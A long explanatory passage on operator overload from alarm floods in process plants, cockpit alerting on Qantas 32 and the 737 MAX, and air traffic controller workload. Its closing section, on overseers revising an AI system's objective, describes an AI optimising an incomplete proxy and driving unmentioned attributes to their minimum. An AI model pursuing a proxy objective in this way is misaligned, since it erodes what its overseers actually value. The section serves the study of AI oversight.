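Atkinson measured agreement using a statistic that is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. The statistic was 0.18 in one upset and 0.20 in the other, far below the 0.67 that researchers usually want before drawing even tentative conclusions. The operators had no special instructions for sorting alarms, so a team with written criteria might agree more. Still, a review that relies on one operator's opinion could easily remove an alarm that another operator depends on.

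Documented cases in which a review deleted an alarm that later mattered are hard to find. They may be rare, but investigators could also miss them because a deleted alarm leaves nothing in the log. The usual rules make such mistakes possible. Suppose someone proposes a third alarm for the solvent tank, which would sound if the pump failed to start. It would warn of the same overflow and require the same response as the high-level alarm, so Emerson would have the team keep only the better of the two. The high-level alarm is probably better because it also detects a blocked outlet. But if the level instrument stuck at 69 per cent, only the pump alarm could give a warning.

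The rule against imagining further failures has the same weakness. It keeps teams from setting priorities too high, but it also leads them to assume that other instruments and safeguards work. In serious accidents, several of these have often failed. A sensible compromise is to keep a second alarm when the consequence is severe and the two alarms use separate instruments. A release of toxic gas would meet that standard, but a spill from the solvent tank probably wouldn't.

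A team can also test proposed changes before making them. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests using the alarms from the past month or year to work out what the alarm load would have been with the changes in place. The same records could show whether the changes would have removed operators' earliest warning of a past upset.

Even a careful review may do little about floods. Emerson cites a finding by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium that peak alarm rates are not closely correlated with how thoroughly a plant has rationalised its alarms. This makes sense because teams judge alarms one at a time. When the acetone plant's condenser fails, the alarms for column pressure, drum level and product quality all have a consequence and may all have a response, so each is justified on its own, but the operator still receives them all at once. Emerson suggests that teams also ask when each alarm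 is useful, so that the control system can suppress it the rest of the time.

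## Reducing the alarms that reach an operator during an upset

Rationalisation mostly lowers the everyday alarm rate, so a plant with a low average rate can still have floods. Beebe, Ferrer and Logerot, in *Alarm Floods and Their Connection to Plant Incidents*, argue that floods happen mainly when a process changes state, for example from running to shut down, and that reviewing fixed alarm settings does not help the operator at that moment. They work for a vendor, but the mechanism is easy to demonstrate.

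In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues simulated a refinery column that separates light hydrocarbons from heavier ones. Eight of its 23 measured variables have alarms. In one scenario, the pump that returns cool liquid to the top of the column weakens, and the disturbance spreads until all eight alarms have sounded, each of them correctly.

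### Stopping an alarm from repeating

A reading that hovers around its limit can set off the same alarm repeatedly. A deadband prevents this by clearing the alarm at a different value from the one that triggers it. Suppose the solvent tank's high-level alarm sounds at 80 per cent and the readings are 79.5, 80.2, 79.6, 80.1, 79.4 and 80.3. Without a deadband, the alarm sounds three times. With a deadband of two percentage points, it sounds once and stays on until the level drops to 78. The drawback is that the alarm stays on after the level has returned to normal, and the operator gets no new alarm if the level rises above 80 again before falling to 78.

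Delays also stop repeats. An on-delay holds an alarm back until the condition has lasted for a set time, and an off-delay keeps the alarm on until the condition has been absent for a set time. An on-delay uses up some of the operator's time to respond. If the delay is $d$, the limit for the tank alarm has to satisfy

$$L \le L_{\text{overflow}} - r(t+d),$$

so a one-minute delay lowers the highest workable limit from 90 to 89 per cent. This hardly matters for the tank, but the same delay would take half the available time from an operator who had two minutes to act. An off-delay doesn't shorten the response time, though the operator finds out later that the condition has ended.

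The choice between an on-delay and an off-delay can determine whether an operator still receives a useful alarm. Toledo's high-flow alarm sounded 22 times in one minute, so each on-off cycle lasted less than three seconds on average. A three-second on-delay could have prevented the alarm from sounding at all. An off-delay of the same length would probably have merged the 22 alarms into one that stayed on.

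The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate recommends deadbands for continuous measurements and delays for on-off switches without a built-in deadband. These methods remove only repeated alarms. Chemical Processing's *Plant Assesses Alarm Displays* describes six simulated floods that averaged 110 alarms in ten minutes but contained only about 30 different alarms. Removing every repeat would have cut the load by almost three-quarters but still left three times the usual flood threshold.

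Shelving lets the operator take an alarm off the main list for a while. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate calls it a last resort for nuisance alarms that automatic methods have missed. It suggests that the control system record who made a temporary change, why, and for how long, and notify someone when that time is up. Shelving works better on a quiet shift than in a flood, when an operator has no time to judge an alarm before shelving it. The Toledo operator shelved two high-level alarms during a flood.

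### Hiding the expected consequences of a fault

With state-based logic, the control system determines whether a piece of equipment is starting, running or stopped, and uses a different set of alarms or limits for each state. A stopped pump should have no flow, so its low-flow alarm is useful only when the pump ought to be running. First-out logic shows the alarm that triggered a shutdown and suppresses the alarms that result from the shutdown. With cause-based grouping, engineers list the alarms that a known fault produces, and the control system shows a single alarm for the fault instead.

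Suppose that low oil pressure trips a gas compressor and 40 alarms follow. A combination of these methods could reduce them to three:

| Alarm | Number | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Low oil pressure, which caused the trip | 1 | Show as first-out |
| Compressor tripped | 1 | Show |
| Low speed, flow, discharge pressure and similar readings on the compressor | 14 | Suppress until restart |
| Pumps and coolers that stop with the compressor | 12 | Suppress until restart |
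| Pressures and flows in neighbouring equipment | 11 | Suppress for five minutes |
| Discharge valve failed to close | 1 | Show |

The logic must first confirm that the compressor has tripped. It should use two signals, such as the trip relay and the shaft speed, because otherwise one faulty sensor could hide 37 alarms on a running compressor. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate forbids suppression that depends on an untrustworthy signal. It also calls for alarm times accurate to a tenth of a second in suppression logic and to one second in the alarm list. First-out logic needs this precision because dozens of alarms can arrive almost together.

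Once the logic has confirmed the trip, it suppresses the 37 expected alarms and starts a timer for the discharge valve. The valve should close within, say, 20 seconds, and the operator gets an alarm only if it doesn't. The logic stops suppressing alarms in neighbouring equipment after five minutes because the pressures should have settled by then. If a pressure is still too high, the operator probably has a second problem.

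At 20 seconds each, 40 alarms would take more than 13 minutes to handle. An operator working through the list in order would finish handling the valve alarm after ten minutes and 20 seconds if it came 31st. If the list had only three alarms, the operator would finish handling the valve alarm within a minute.

The 37 alarms should still be available on more detailed displays. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate distinguishes this kind of suppression from filtering, which removes an alarm from every part of the system, and recommends against filtering. Keeping the expected alarms available also lets operators use them after a shutdown to check that everything stopped as it should.

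### Testing alarm reduction on operators

Reducing the number of alarms doesn't necessarily make operators perform better. O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2000) tested the effect of removing alarms in a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*. Six two-person crews from the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland each dealt with 16 upsets on a full simulator in Halden, Norway. In some trials the researchers removed nuisance alarms, leaving about half the original number. In others they also removed redundant alarms, such as those for the known effects of a cause that already had an alarm, leaving about a quarter.

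Every crew detected and handled every disturbance, and reducing the alarms made little difference to how well they did it. No feature of the alarm system had a statistically significant effect on an index of the plant's condition. Alarm reduction affected a score for the operators' actions, but the effect depended on how complex the upset was. The researchers ran many statistical tests with a lenient threshold for significance, and they warned against relying on isolated results.

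The operators still strongly preferred fewer alarms. All 12 ranked the unreduced alarms last, and 10 ranked the largest reduction first. Ten also preferred having the removed alarms available on request to seeing them on a separate low-priority list, which they feared might distract them.

O'Hara and colleagues think performance changed so little because the operators had other good sources of information. When the alarm list filled up, many switched to alarm tiles, which stay in fixed positions on the screen. One said he stopped using the alarm system once he recognised the disturbance. This explanation is plausible, but six crews are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Alarm reduction might help more where the displays are poorer, and the researchers suggested repeating part of the study in a conventional control room.

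Earlier experiments that O'Hara and colleagues review had mixed results. In a 1980s study of seven crews, halving the alarms had little effect. Crews detected 81 per cent of events early in a scenario but 51 per cent of late ones, and none of the alarm systems prevented the drop. A Japanese system lowered the priority of some alarms according to the plant's state and known causes. Nine crews identified the first fault no sooner with this system, but they detected a second fault faster in three of four scenarios. When another experiment suppressed the alarms that normally follow a reactor and turbine trip, operators missed half as many unusual alarms as they did with a typical tile display. Alarm reduction may therefore help most when a second problem appears during the first, although the seven-crew study is evidence against this.

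A more recent experiment cut the alarms much further. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* (2021) reports that the Center for Operator Performance tested 11 operators from a Canadian ethylene plant on a simulator. In each of four scenarios, a refrigeration compressor tripped, and then a valve stuck open while the display showed it as closed. State-based logic reduced the alarms from about 250 to about five. In some scenarios the operators also had "safe park", a program that automates most of the response to the trip, and it reduced their control actions from about 120 to about eight.

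With fewer alarms, the operators reported a much lower workload, but the plant burned off about as much excess gas in its flare. Safe park lowered both workload and flaring. The researchers totalled the flaring only until the operator identified the faulty valve, so the similar amount of flaring with fewer alarms suggests that a shorter alarm list didn't help operators find the valve much sooner. That isn't very surprising, since the display showed the valve as closed and the flood presumably included no alarm for it.

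The test may also have understated the value of fewer alarms. The operators knew in advance that the compressor would trip and that a valve would fail, so they didn't need the alarms to work out what had happened. They also knew safe park from their own plant, whereas the five-alarm list was new to them. But utilisation could still explain the result. If each control action took ten seconds, 120 of them would take 20 minutes, and removing alarms would save none of that time.

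### Making a flood easier to read

According to Chemical Processing, a 2006 project by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium found that configuration techniques could shrink alarm floods a lot but could not, on their own, make them small enough for people to handle. The consortium therefore looked for better ways to display the remaining alarms.

The usual display is a list in order of arrival. In a flood, alarms move down the list while the operator is reading them, and important ones soon disappear onto later pages. The operators in the Loviisa study disliked scrolling and mostly stopped doing it when busy. Eight of the 12 preferred a mixed display, with tiles for the key alarms and a list for the details. Tiles let an operator recognise an alarm by its position without reading it, but they don't show the order in which alarms arrived. With about 1,400 alarms on tiles, the operators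 sometimes had trouble finding the new ones.

Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries*, compared the standard alarm list with two new displays. Both added an overview of recent alarms in each equipment area, and one arranged them along a timeline. In each of six simulated floods, 45 console operators from Sasol's synthetic fuel plants in Secunda, South Africa, had to identify where the problems were, which alarms were key and what was wrong.

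Operators did better if they used the overview to choose an area, read only its alarms and then acknowledged them together. The strategy helped more with the timeline than with the standard display. This is a correlation, so the better operators may have been more likely to use the strategy. The participants didn't have to control a plant at the same time, so the study measured how well they understood the alarms, not whether they could have prevented an accident.

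All the operators had learned the strategy in a two-hour training session, but many went back to reading the whole list, as they did at work. Some thought they were doing better this way because they noticed fewer alarms. Feedback on their performance might have corrected that impression, but the training included none. In a later three-month trial in a control room, all the operators at one console and half of those at another chose to use the timeline display. Their choice is good evidence that they liked the display, but weaker evidence that it made the plant safer.

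### Upsets that the rules don't fit

Suppression depends on someone working out in advance what a fault will do, and the alarms alone may not identify the fault. Adhitya and colleagues simulated six faults on their column, and only two produced a unique sequence of alarms. Losing the hot oil that heats the bottom of the column produced the same sequence as a fouled heater, though an operator could distinguish them using a flow reading that had no alarm. Loss of cooling water and a fouled condenser also produced identical sequences, and no measurement in the simulation could distinguish them. If a cause-based rule named only one of these two faults, the operator would sometimes respond to the wrong one.

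First-out logic has a similar limitation because the first alarm may indicate a symptom rather than the cause. When the column's pump weakened, the first alarm was for high temperature at the top of the column. Earlier warning doesn't necessarily solve this problem. When Adhitya and colleagues warned people of alarms that were about to occur, people made diagnoses faster but no more accurately.

The greatest danger is that a suppressed alarm may have a different cause from the expected one. Suppose vibration during the compressor trip cracks the discharge pipe. The trip would lower the discharge pressure anyway, so the logic suppresses the low-pressure alarm, and the operator sees the same three alarms as in an ordinary trip. A gas detector could still reveal the leak, unless someone had also listed its alarm as expected. Fire and gas alarms should therefore be exempt from this kind of suppression.

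Suppression can still be worth the risk, because operators also miss alarms in a flood. Let $m_f$ be the chance that an operator overlooks the important alarm in the full flood, $m_s$ the chance of overlooking it on the shortened list, and $h$ the chance that the logic hides it. If the operator never checks the suppressed alarms, suppression reduces the chance of missing the important one when

$$h + (1-h)\,m_s < m_f.$$

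Suppose operators would overlook the alarm 30 per cent of the time in the flood and 5 per cent of the time on the short list. Suppression is better as long as $h$, the share of upsets in which the logic hides the alarm, is below about 26 per cent. $h$ may be close to zero for a compressor trip that engineers have studied carefully, but nobody can estimate it for an upset that no one has imagined.

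The Loviisa operators did not identify any important information that the rules had removed in the 16 scenarios. This is encouraging, but if the rules hid something important in one upset in six, 16 randomly chosen upsets would still reveal no problem about 5 per cent of the time. Experts devised the scenarios rather than drawing them at random, so the results are weak evidence about upsets that experts would not think of. One operator said he preferred the maximum reduction only on the assumption that the logic was completely correct.

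Changes to the plant can also make a suppression rule wrong. A new bypass, for example, could let liquid reach a vessel in a way the original engineers had ruled out. Engineers should therefore review the rules whenever they change the equipment, even temporarily.

### Putting the process in a safe state

When the operator can't handle the load, the remaining option is to stop the process or put it in a state where it can safely wait. After the Milford Haven explosion, Britain's safety regulator, HSE, concluded that a plant's safety should not ultimately depend on an operator responding to a control-system alarm (HSE, 1997). HSE's *Control systems* describes automatic functions that detect the start of a hazard and end it, including trips, interlocks and emergency shutdown. An interlock can act regardless of how many alarms are waiting for the operator.

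Some upsets overwhelm the operator before they reach an interlock's limit, so plants also need a rule for when to shut down by hand. A simple one compares the backlog with the time left. If $n$ unexplained alarms are waiting, each takes $s$ seconds to handle, and the process will reach a dangerous limit in $t$ seconds, the operator can't count on reaching the important alarm in time when

$$ns > t.$$

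An operator who spends 20 seconds on each of 40 alarms needs 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, to get through them. If a vessel could overflow in ten minutes, shutting down at once would be safer than working through the list. In practice, nobody may know how much time is left, which is a good reason to shut down early.

Before an upset, someone should set the rule for when to shut down, because overloaded people can be poor judges of how well they are coping. The Sasol operators who thought they were doing better because they noticed fewer alarms could easily have decided to keep the plant running. Commercial pressure also favors continuing, since a shutdown reduces production. At Toledo, staff kept the unstable crude tower running.

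Muting alarms is not a substitute for shutting down the plant. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate discusses a "silent control room" function that would let operators turn off or reduce all alarm sounds for a limited time during a severe upset. It recommends against relying on this function because muting could conceal the faults that make the alarm system unusable. If a plant has such a function, safety-critical alarms must still sound.

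Shutting down has its own risks. Chemical Processing notes that sudden changes in pressure and temperature during an outage make leaks more likely, and a manual shutdown can add a lot of work for an operator who is already overloaded. At the ethylene plant it took about 120 control actions, so automating the shutdown may help more than removing another hundred alarms. Some processes also need attention after they stop. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat, and the core at Three Mile Island melted because the operators did not keep it cool.

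## Handling bursts of alerts in cockpits and heavy traffic in air traffic control

A plant operator who falls too far behind may be able to shut the process down, but pilots have to work through a burst of alarms while the aircraft keeps flying. Designers help pilots mainly by prioritizing alarms in advance. Air traffic controllers can't halt the aircraft already under their control, but traffic managers can limit how many more enter their airspace.

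### How aircraft ration alerts

Aviation's word for an alarm is "alert". The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets requirements for alerts on large aircraft in *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), which sorts them by how soon pilots need to know about them and act.

| Level | When pilots must know | When pilots must act | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
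| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | No set time | Possibly later | Anything but red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach pilots through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Where necessary, the system must also rank alerts within each level. Every alert must disappear when its cause does, so stale alarms shouldn't build up in the cockpit.

Pilots can silence each warning as it occurs, unless it has to be continuous. Turning off a faulty alert that keeps distracting them must be harder, so that nobody does it by accident or out of habit. The cockpit must then show clearly that the alert is off.

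The FAA first amended this rule in 2010, 33 years after it took effect. When it proposed the change, it argued that conditions pilots don't need to know about should not trigger an alert. Rationalisation teams in plants apply much the same test. But an aircraft manufacturer can do the work once for a whole aircraft type, whereas refineries differ so much that each has to repeat most of it.

On the Airbus A380, the electronic centralised aircraft monitoring (ECAM) function shows the most important alert first, together with the procedure for dealing with it. One pilot flies while the other reads each step aloud, carries it out and marks it as done. For some switches, both pilots must agree that they have the right one. If a more important alert arrives, it interrupts the current procedure. After the last procedure, a status page shows which systems no longer work and what the pilots must do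 before landing.

ECAM also divides a flight into 12 phases and holds back many messages in some of them, particularly during take-off and the initial climb, when a distraction could be dangerous. This resembles state-based suppression in a plant.

Ranking messages by urgency gets the urgent ones answered sooner, but it doesn't reduce the number to be handled. Fifty messages at 40 seconds each still take more than half an hour, and the crew has to keep the aircraft safe in the meantime.

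### The messages on Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in one of the four engines of a Qantas A380, about four minutes after the aircraft left Singapore with 469 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the flight in *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013). Fragments of the disc damaged about 650 wires. This disrupted the fuel system, hydraulics, electrical power, flight controls and brakes, and set off messages about systems all over the aircraft.

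Press reports soon after the accident gave a total of 54 messages. The pilots later listed 17 kinds of fault, several of which had produced more than one message. They told air traffic control that they would need about 30 minutes to work through everything, but the initial procedures took about 50. If the figure of 54 is right, each message took nearly a minute on average, at least twice as long as the professionals in Buddaraju's study spent on an alarm. An aircraft procedure can have many steps, and the pilots also stopped to discuss what the messages meant.

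They could take 50 minutes because the aircraft was still controllable and had plenty of fuel. The autopilot still worked, so the captain didn't have to fly by hand while the first officer handled the messages. They circled within 30 nautical miles of the airport and kept checking that they had enough fuel to continue working through the backlog.

The flight also had five pilots instead of the usual three. A check captain was in training, and a more senior one was supervising him. The second officer, who was there to relieve the other pilots, went into the cabin to look at the damage and saw fuel leaking from the left wing. The extra pilots worked out the landing distance and helped keep the passengers informed.

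Even so, cabin crew tried to call the captain about the damage and got no answer. The airline sent a message about the failures, which the pilots had time only to acknowledge.

The ATSB concluded that the captain and first officer would probably have responded in much the same way without the extra pilots, though they might have taken longer or dropped less important tasks. Nobody can test this by rerunning the flight with fewer pilots, but it is plausible because the training and procedures assumed a normal crew and there was no deadline that a slower crew would have missed. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, went further in Flight Safety Australia's *QF32 and the black swan* (2016), saying that any Qantas crew would have done just as well, though he had reasons to be generous to his colleagues.

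The pilots still had to judge whether to follow the list. About nine minutes after the first message, they began to doubt ECAM because it reported a fault in a hydraulic system driven by the engines on the undamaged side. They checked the engine and hydraulic displays, decided that ECAM was probably working and continued through its messages. Airbus later confirmed that every message reflected a real condition. The pilots decided not to follow later instructions to move fuel between tanks, because they weren't sure the fuel system was intact. Some fuel messages also reappeared after the pilots had dealt with them, because one procedure reset the system that measured the fuel.

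The message logic also assumed that the pilots could shut down every engine after landing. ECAM normally holds some messages back until the last engine has stopped. The damage left the pilots with no way to shut down one engine, which kept running for about three hours after landing, so ECAM continued to hold those messages back. Plant engineers run the same risk when they write suppression rules that rely on a particular sequence of events.

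The aircraft landed about an hour and three-quarters after the engine failed, and nobody on board was hurt. This is good evidence that a trained crew can work through a very long list of alerts if the aircraft stays flyable for long enough. It is much weaker evidence about how crews cope when they have only a few minutes.

### The 737 MAX accidents

The crews of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had only minutes to respond before impact. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 near Ejere, Ethiopia, in March 2019. All 346 people on the two flights died.

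*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines how Boeing assessed the safety of the 737 MAX. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on a single sensor for that angle. On both flights that crashed, the sensor on the captain's side read much too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down when it shouldn't have.

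The same false reading set off several alerts. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and messages reported that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The pilots also had to pull harder on the controls to keep climbing. MCAS was turning the stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail. The right response was the runaway stabiliser procedure, which includes flipping two switches to cut off the stabiliser's electric motor. But a crew faced with a stall warning and two disagreement messages could reasonably have started with a different checklist. Unlike the A380, the 737 had no central system to rank the alerts and show a procedure for each.

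MCAS also left the pilots little time to think. If they raised the nose with the trim switches and the false reading continued, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight, this happened more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the pilots countered every push until the last few.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake, and had tested pilots' responses in a simulator. But the tests reproduced only the stabiliser movement that MCAS would cause. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the column and noticed the nose drop, while the column did not shake and there were no other alerts. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem and correct it at once, so it classed the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The design therefore had to meet less demanding safety requirements.

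The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of several simultaneous alerts on pilots' responses. FAA guidance had allowed those assumptions, and Boeing used them for flight controls on all its models. The tests measured how pilots handle one problem with clear symptoms. Using the handling time from a quiet shift to estimate utilisation during an alarm flood would be the same mistake.

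Regulators already knew that combinations of alerts could matter. Under guidance from the US Department of Transportation (2013), a manufacturer might have to demonstrate any likely combination of simultaneous alerts to show that an alerting system complied with the rule. Boeing left such combinations out of a separate assessment of how dangerous an MCAS failure would be.

It's harder to say how much the extra alerts contributed to the crashes. The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports and noted that training, design and a pilot's earlier experience also affect how pilots respond. The pilots on Lion Air's previous flight in the same aircraft had the same faulty reading and many of the same alerts, yet cut off the motor and landed safely. They had an off-duty pilot in the cockpit and, like the Qantas crew, may have benefited from the extra help. The Ethiopian pilots also used the cut-off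 switches, but the aircraft was still out of balance, and they struggled to hold the nose up. Flight data suggest that they later switched the motor back on, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. Because they had found the right switches, confusion about which alert to answer can explain only part of that accident.

A ranked list might not have been enough either. Air France flight 447, an Airbus with ECAM, crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed probes. French investigators concluded that the series of messages on the display had not helped the pilots diagnose the fault quickly. ECAM ranks failures by severity, but several failures can share a cause that does not appear in any of the messages.

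### What has changed since the crashes

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume that a pilot will respond correctly and immediately. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways to test these assumptions and to set standards for cockpit systems that help pilots identify the most urgent action.

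In November 2020 the FAA required new software before the 737 MAX could fly again. MCAS now compares two sensors, and it can't keep pushing the nose down in response to the same reading. This change is probably a stronger remedy than better alerts, because one faulty sensor no longer creates the emergency that pilots failed to manage.

A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Starting two years after that, the FAA could certify a large airliner only if its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped pilots prioritise their actions. In December 2022 Congress exempted two versions of the 737 MAX that were still uncertified. In return it required a further check on the angle sensors and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning, which Boeing must also fit to existing aircraft. The two exempted versions still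 have no central list showing pilots which alert to deal with first.

### How traffic managers limit a controller's load

Air traffic managers divide the sky into sectors and make one controller, or a small team, responsible for each. In the United States, every sector that handles aircraft cruising between airports has a threshold called the monitor alert parameter. If a computer predicts that the sector will hold more aircraft than this, traffic managers have to consider reducing the load.

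The FAA's starting value depends on how long an aircraft usually spends in the sector. It is 5 aircraft for a three-minute crossing, 10 for six minutes and 15 for nine, up to a maximum of 18. The relation $N = \lambda T$ holds for aircraft in a sector as it does for unfinished alarms, with $T$ now the crossing time. For the six-minute sector, it gives

$$\lambda = \frac{N}{T} = \frac{10}{360} = \frac{1}{36},$$

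or one new aircraft every 36 seconds. The figures for three and nine minutes imply the same rate. The limit is therefore mainly on how fast aircraft arrive, as it is for alarms. The maximum of 18 matters in larger sectors, where a slower stream of aircraft could still leave the controller with too many to compare with each other.

Managers can let a sector exceed the parameter briefly if the traffic is simple, or they can send aircraft around the sector, space them further apart or delay them on the ground. They can usually act in time because airlines file flight plans before departure.

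Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic agency, has estimated capacity using a measure closer to utilisation. It simulates the controller's tasks and treats a sector as full when those tasks take up 42 minutes of an hour, or 70 per cent. Cummings and Guerlain proposed the same limit after their missile experiment, though neither figure proves the other.

Managers can also split a busy sector between two controllers. Suppose that in ten minutes a controller spends 20 seconds on each aircraft and two seconds comparing each pair. With 16 aircraft, there are 120 pairs and 560 seconds of work, which is 93 per cent utilisation. If two controllers took eight aircraft each, each would have only 28 pairs to compare and 216 seconds of work. But they would also have to hand over aircraft that cross between them. If eight aircraft cross and each handover takes 15 seconds of both controllers' time, each controller's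 work rises to 336 seconds, or 56 per cent utilisation. The split creates 20 per cent more work overall, but by the queueing formula a new task would take 2.3 times its handling time to complete instead of 15 times.

The benefit of splitting a sector also depends on where managers divide it. If they cut a six-minute sector in half across the direction of travel, every aircraft passes through two three-minute sectors, each with a limit of five. The combined limit is still ten aircraft, and only one can enter every 36 seconds. If they instead split the sector by altitude, each half keeps a six-minute crossing and a limit of ten, so the total doubles as long as traffic divides evenly between the levels. Managers eventually run out of useful splits, because controllers of very small sectors spend much of their time on handovers.

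The sector has to be split before the controller is overloaded, because briefing a second controller on every aircraft takes attention that the first controller can't spare once the sector is too busy.

### Controlling traffic and only watching it

Traffic limits are set for controllers who give aircraft their instructions. In the 1990s aviation planners proposed free flight, a system in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only if two aircraft were about to come too close. Controllers would have less to do for each aircraft, so by a simple time budget they should be able to watch more of them.

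In *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management* (2001), Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman asked professional controllers to detect conflicts in a simulator, in moderate and high traffic, while either controlling the aircraft or only monitoring them. The controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they only monitored, particularly in high traffic.

A likely reason is that controllers learn where aircraft are going by directing them. Someone who has just told a pilot to climb already knows to look for traffic above. Someone who only watches has to work out each aircraft's path from the screen, which gets harder as traffic increases. In the study of conflict alerts by Wickens and colleagues, controllers often acted before the alert sounded, which also suggests that active controllers know a lot about their traffic.

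So a task that takes less of a person's time can still leave them worse at spotting trouble. Anyone who gives people more to watch because automation has taken over the work should directly test how well they detect problems, in heavy traffic as well as light. A simulator study can't show how large the loss would be after months on the job, when controllers might have learned better ways to monitor or become less attentive.

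### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. That evening one tower position handled both helicopters and local control, which covers aircraft using the runways. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* notes that the tower combined these jobs during a busy period. One controller told investigators they had felt "overwhelmed", KION reported.

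The NTSB's final report came out in February 2026, according to Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026). The NTSB found that the tower team's loss of situation awareness and degraded performance were causal factors, due partly to the high workload of the combined positions. It also blamed the lack of a process for assessing risks as they developed during a shift. This conclusion is firmer than the CSB's about the alarm flood at Toledo.

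Before the NTSB's final report came out, KION reported that the board considered the tower adequately staffed and did not think that staffing levels alone had caused the crash. A tower can have enough controllers on duty and still give one of them too much to do. A count of staff per shift would not have shown this problem, just as a monthly average did not show the flood at Toledo.

Splitting the positions might not have prevented the collision. The FAA had placed a helicopter route very close to a runway approach, and the NTSB found that the air traffic system relied too much on pilots to see and avoid each other. The helicopter's pilots thought they could see the jet but were looking at a different aircraft. They also missed part of a message because a radio transmission was blocked. A separate helicopter controller would have had more time to notice the two aircraft converging, but would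 still have had to doubt the pilots' report and coordinate with the controller handling the jet.

The lack of a risk assessment may be the most useful finding for other workplaces. Combining two positions makes sense when traffic is light, but someone has to notice when it becomes too heavy for one controller. A controller with a heavy workload is poorly placed to notice this. A supervisor could split the positions at a traffic level chosen in advance, or before a period that is usually busy.

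### What plants can borrow from aviation

In an airliner, one pilot flies while the other works through the alert messages. A single board operator in a plant has to control the process and answer the alarms, and each job interrupts the other. The plant could assign the two jobs to different people during an upset, provided that they practise together. Adding someone who hasn't practised may help less, because the operator has to stop and explain what is happening.

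Plants can copy the cockpit practice of ranking messages and attaching procedures to them for faults that engineers have studied. Extending this to every upset would be hard because plants differ and keep changing. Even on the A380, the pilots had to judge whether to trust the list of messages.

Work is easier to divide in air traffic control than in a refinery, because most aircraft in one sector have no effect on those in another until they reach the boundary. In a refinery, water from one drum can upset units far downstream within hours, as it did at Toledo, so two operators who split a console may each see only part of the problem. The best place to divide a console is probably where the fewest flows pass from one operator's units to the other's.

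Plant operators can also limit their workload to some extent by cutting the feed, which slows many processes and gives them more time. They can't predict a pump failure the way air traffic managers can predict traffic from flight plans, but they know when the plant will start up or shut down, which is when alarms are likely to be most frequent. A manager can schedule a second operator for those periods, just as a traffic manager opens another sector before the busy hour.

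## Calculating what an overseer must track to revise an AI objective

Engineers choose the variables on an operator's console in advance, but an overseer who keeps revising an AI system's objective must repeatedly work out which attributes matter most, because the answer changes as the system changes the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a model to show how incomplete objectives do harm, and the same model can be used to determine when revising them is effective. If we also assume a time for a person to assess one attribute, we can calculate a rough limit on how fast the system can safely act.

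### Why an incomplete objective goes wrong

In the model, the overseer cares about $L$ attributes, and $s_i$ is the level of attribute $i$. The overseer's utility $U$ rises with every $s_i$. Resources are limited, so a combination of levels is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every $s_i$. Once the resources run out, raising one attribute means lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum level.

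The overseer can change the world only through the AI system. They give it a proxy objective that refers to $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$, and the system gradually raises that objective as far as it can without taking anything else into account.

According to Theorem 1, if the state of the world settles, every attribute left out of the proxy objective will be at its lowest possible value. The proof is short. If one of these attributes were above that value, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. That would increase the objective, so the state would not have settled.

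That isn't necessarily a disaster, since the attributes' minimum values might be acceptable. Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which the overseer's utility eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy objective includes. Extreme changes in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, if every attribute brings less and less benefit per unit of resource as it rises, requires at least some minimum amount of resources for each extra unit, and has a value and resource requirement that don't depend on the other attributes.

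A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, called this independence "an incredibly strong assumption". The assumption rules out, for instance, a service on which varied content is worth more when people engage with it thoughtfully. NeurIPS's *Consequences of Misaligned AI Meta Review* (2020) also mentions a concern about how far the results apply to real-world settings. The model is more useful for showing how the harm happens than for predicting how large it will be.

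### A worked example

The content recommendation service described earlier has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The overseer's utility is their sum, and the resource limit means their squares can add up to at most 100. Each further increase in an attribute therefore uses more of the resource. Going from 2 to 3 uses 5 units, while going from 6 to 7 uses 13.

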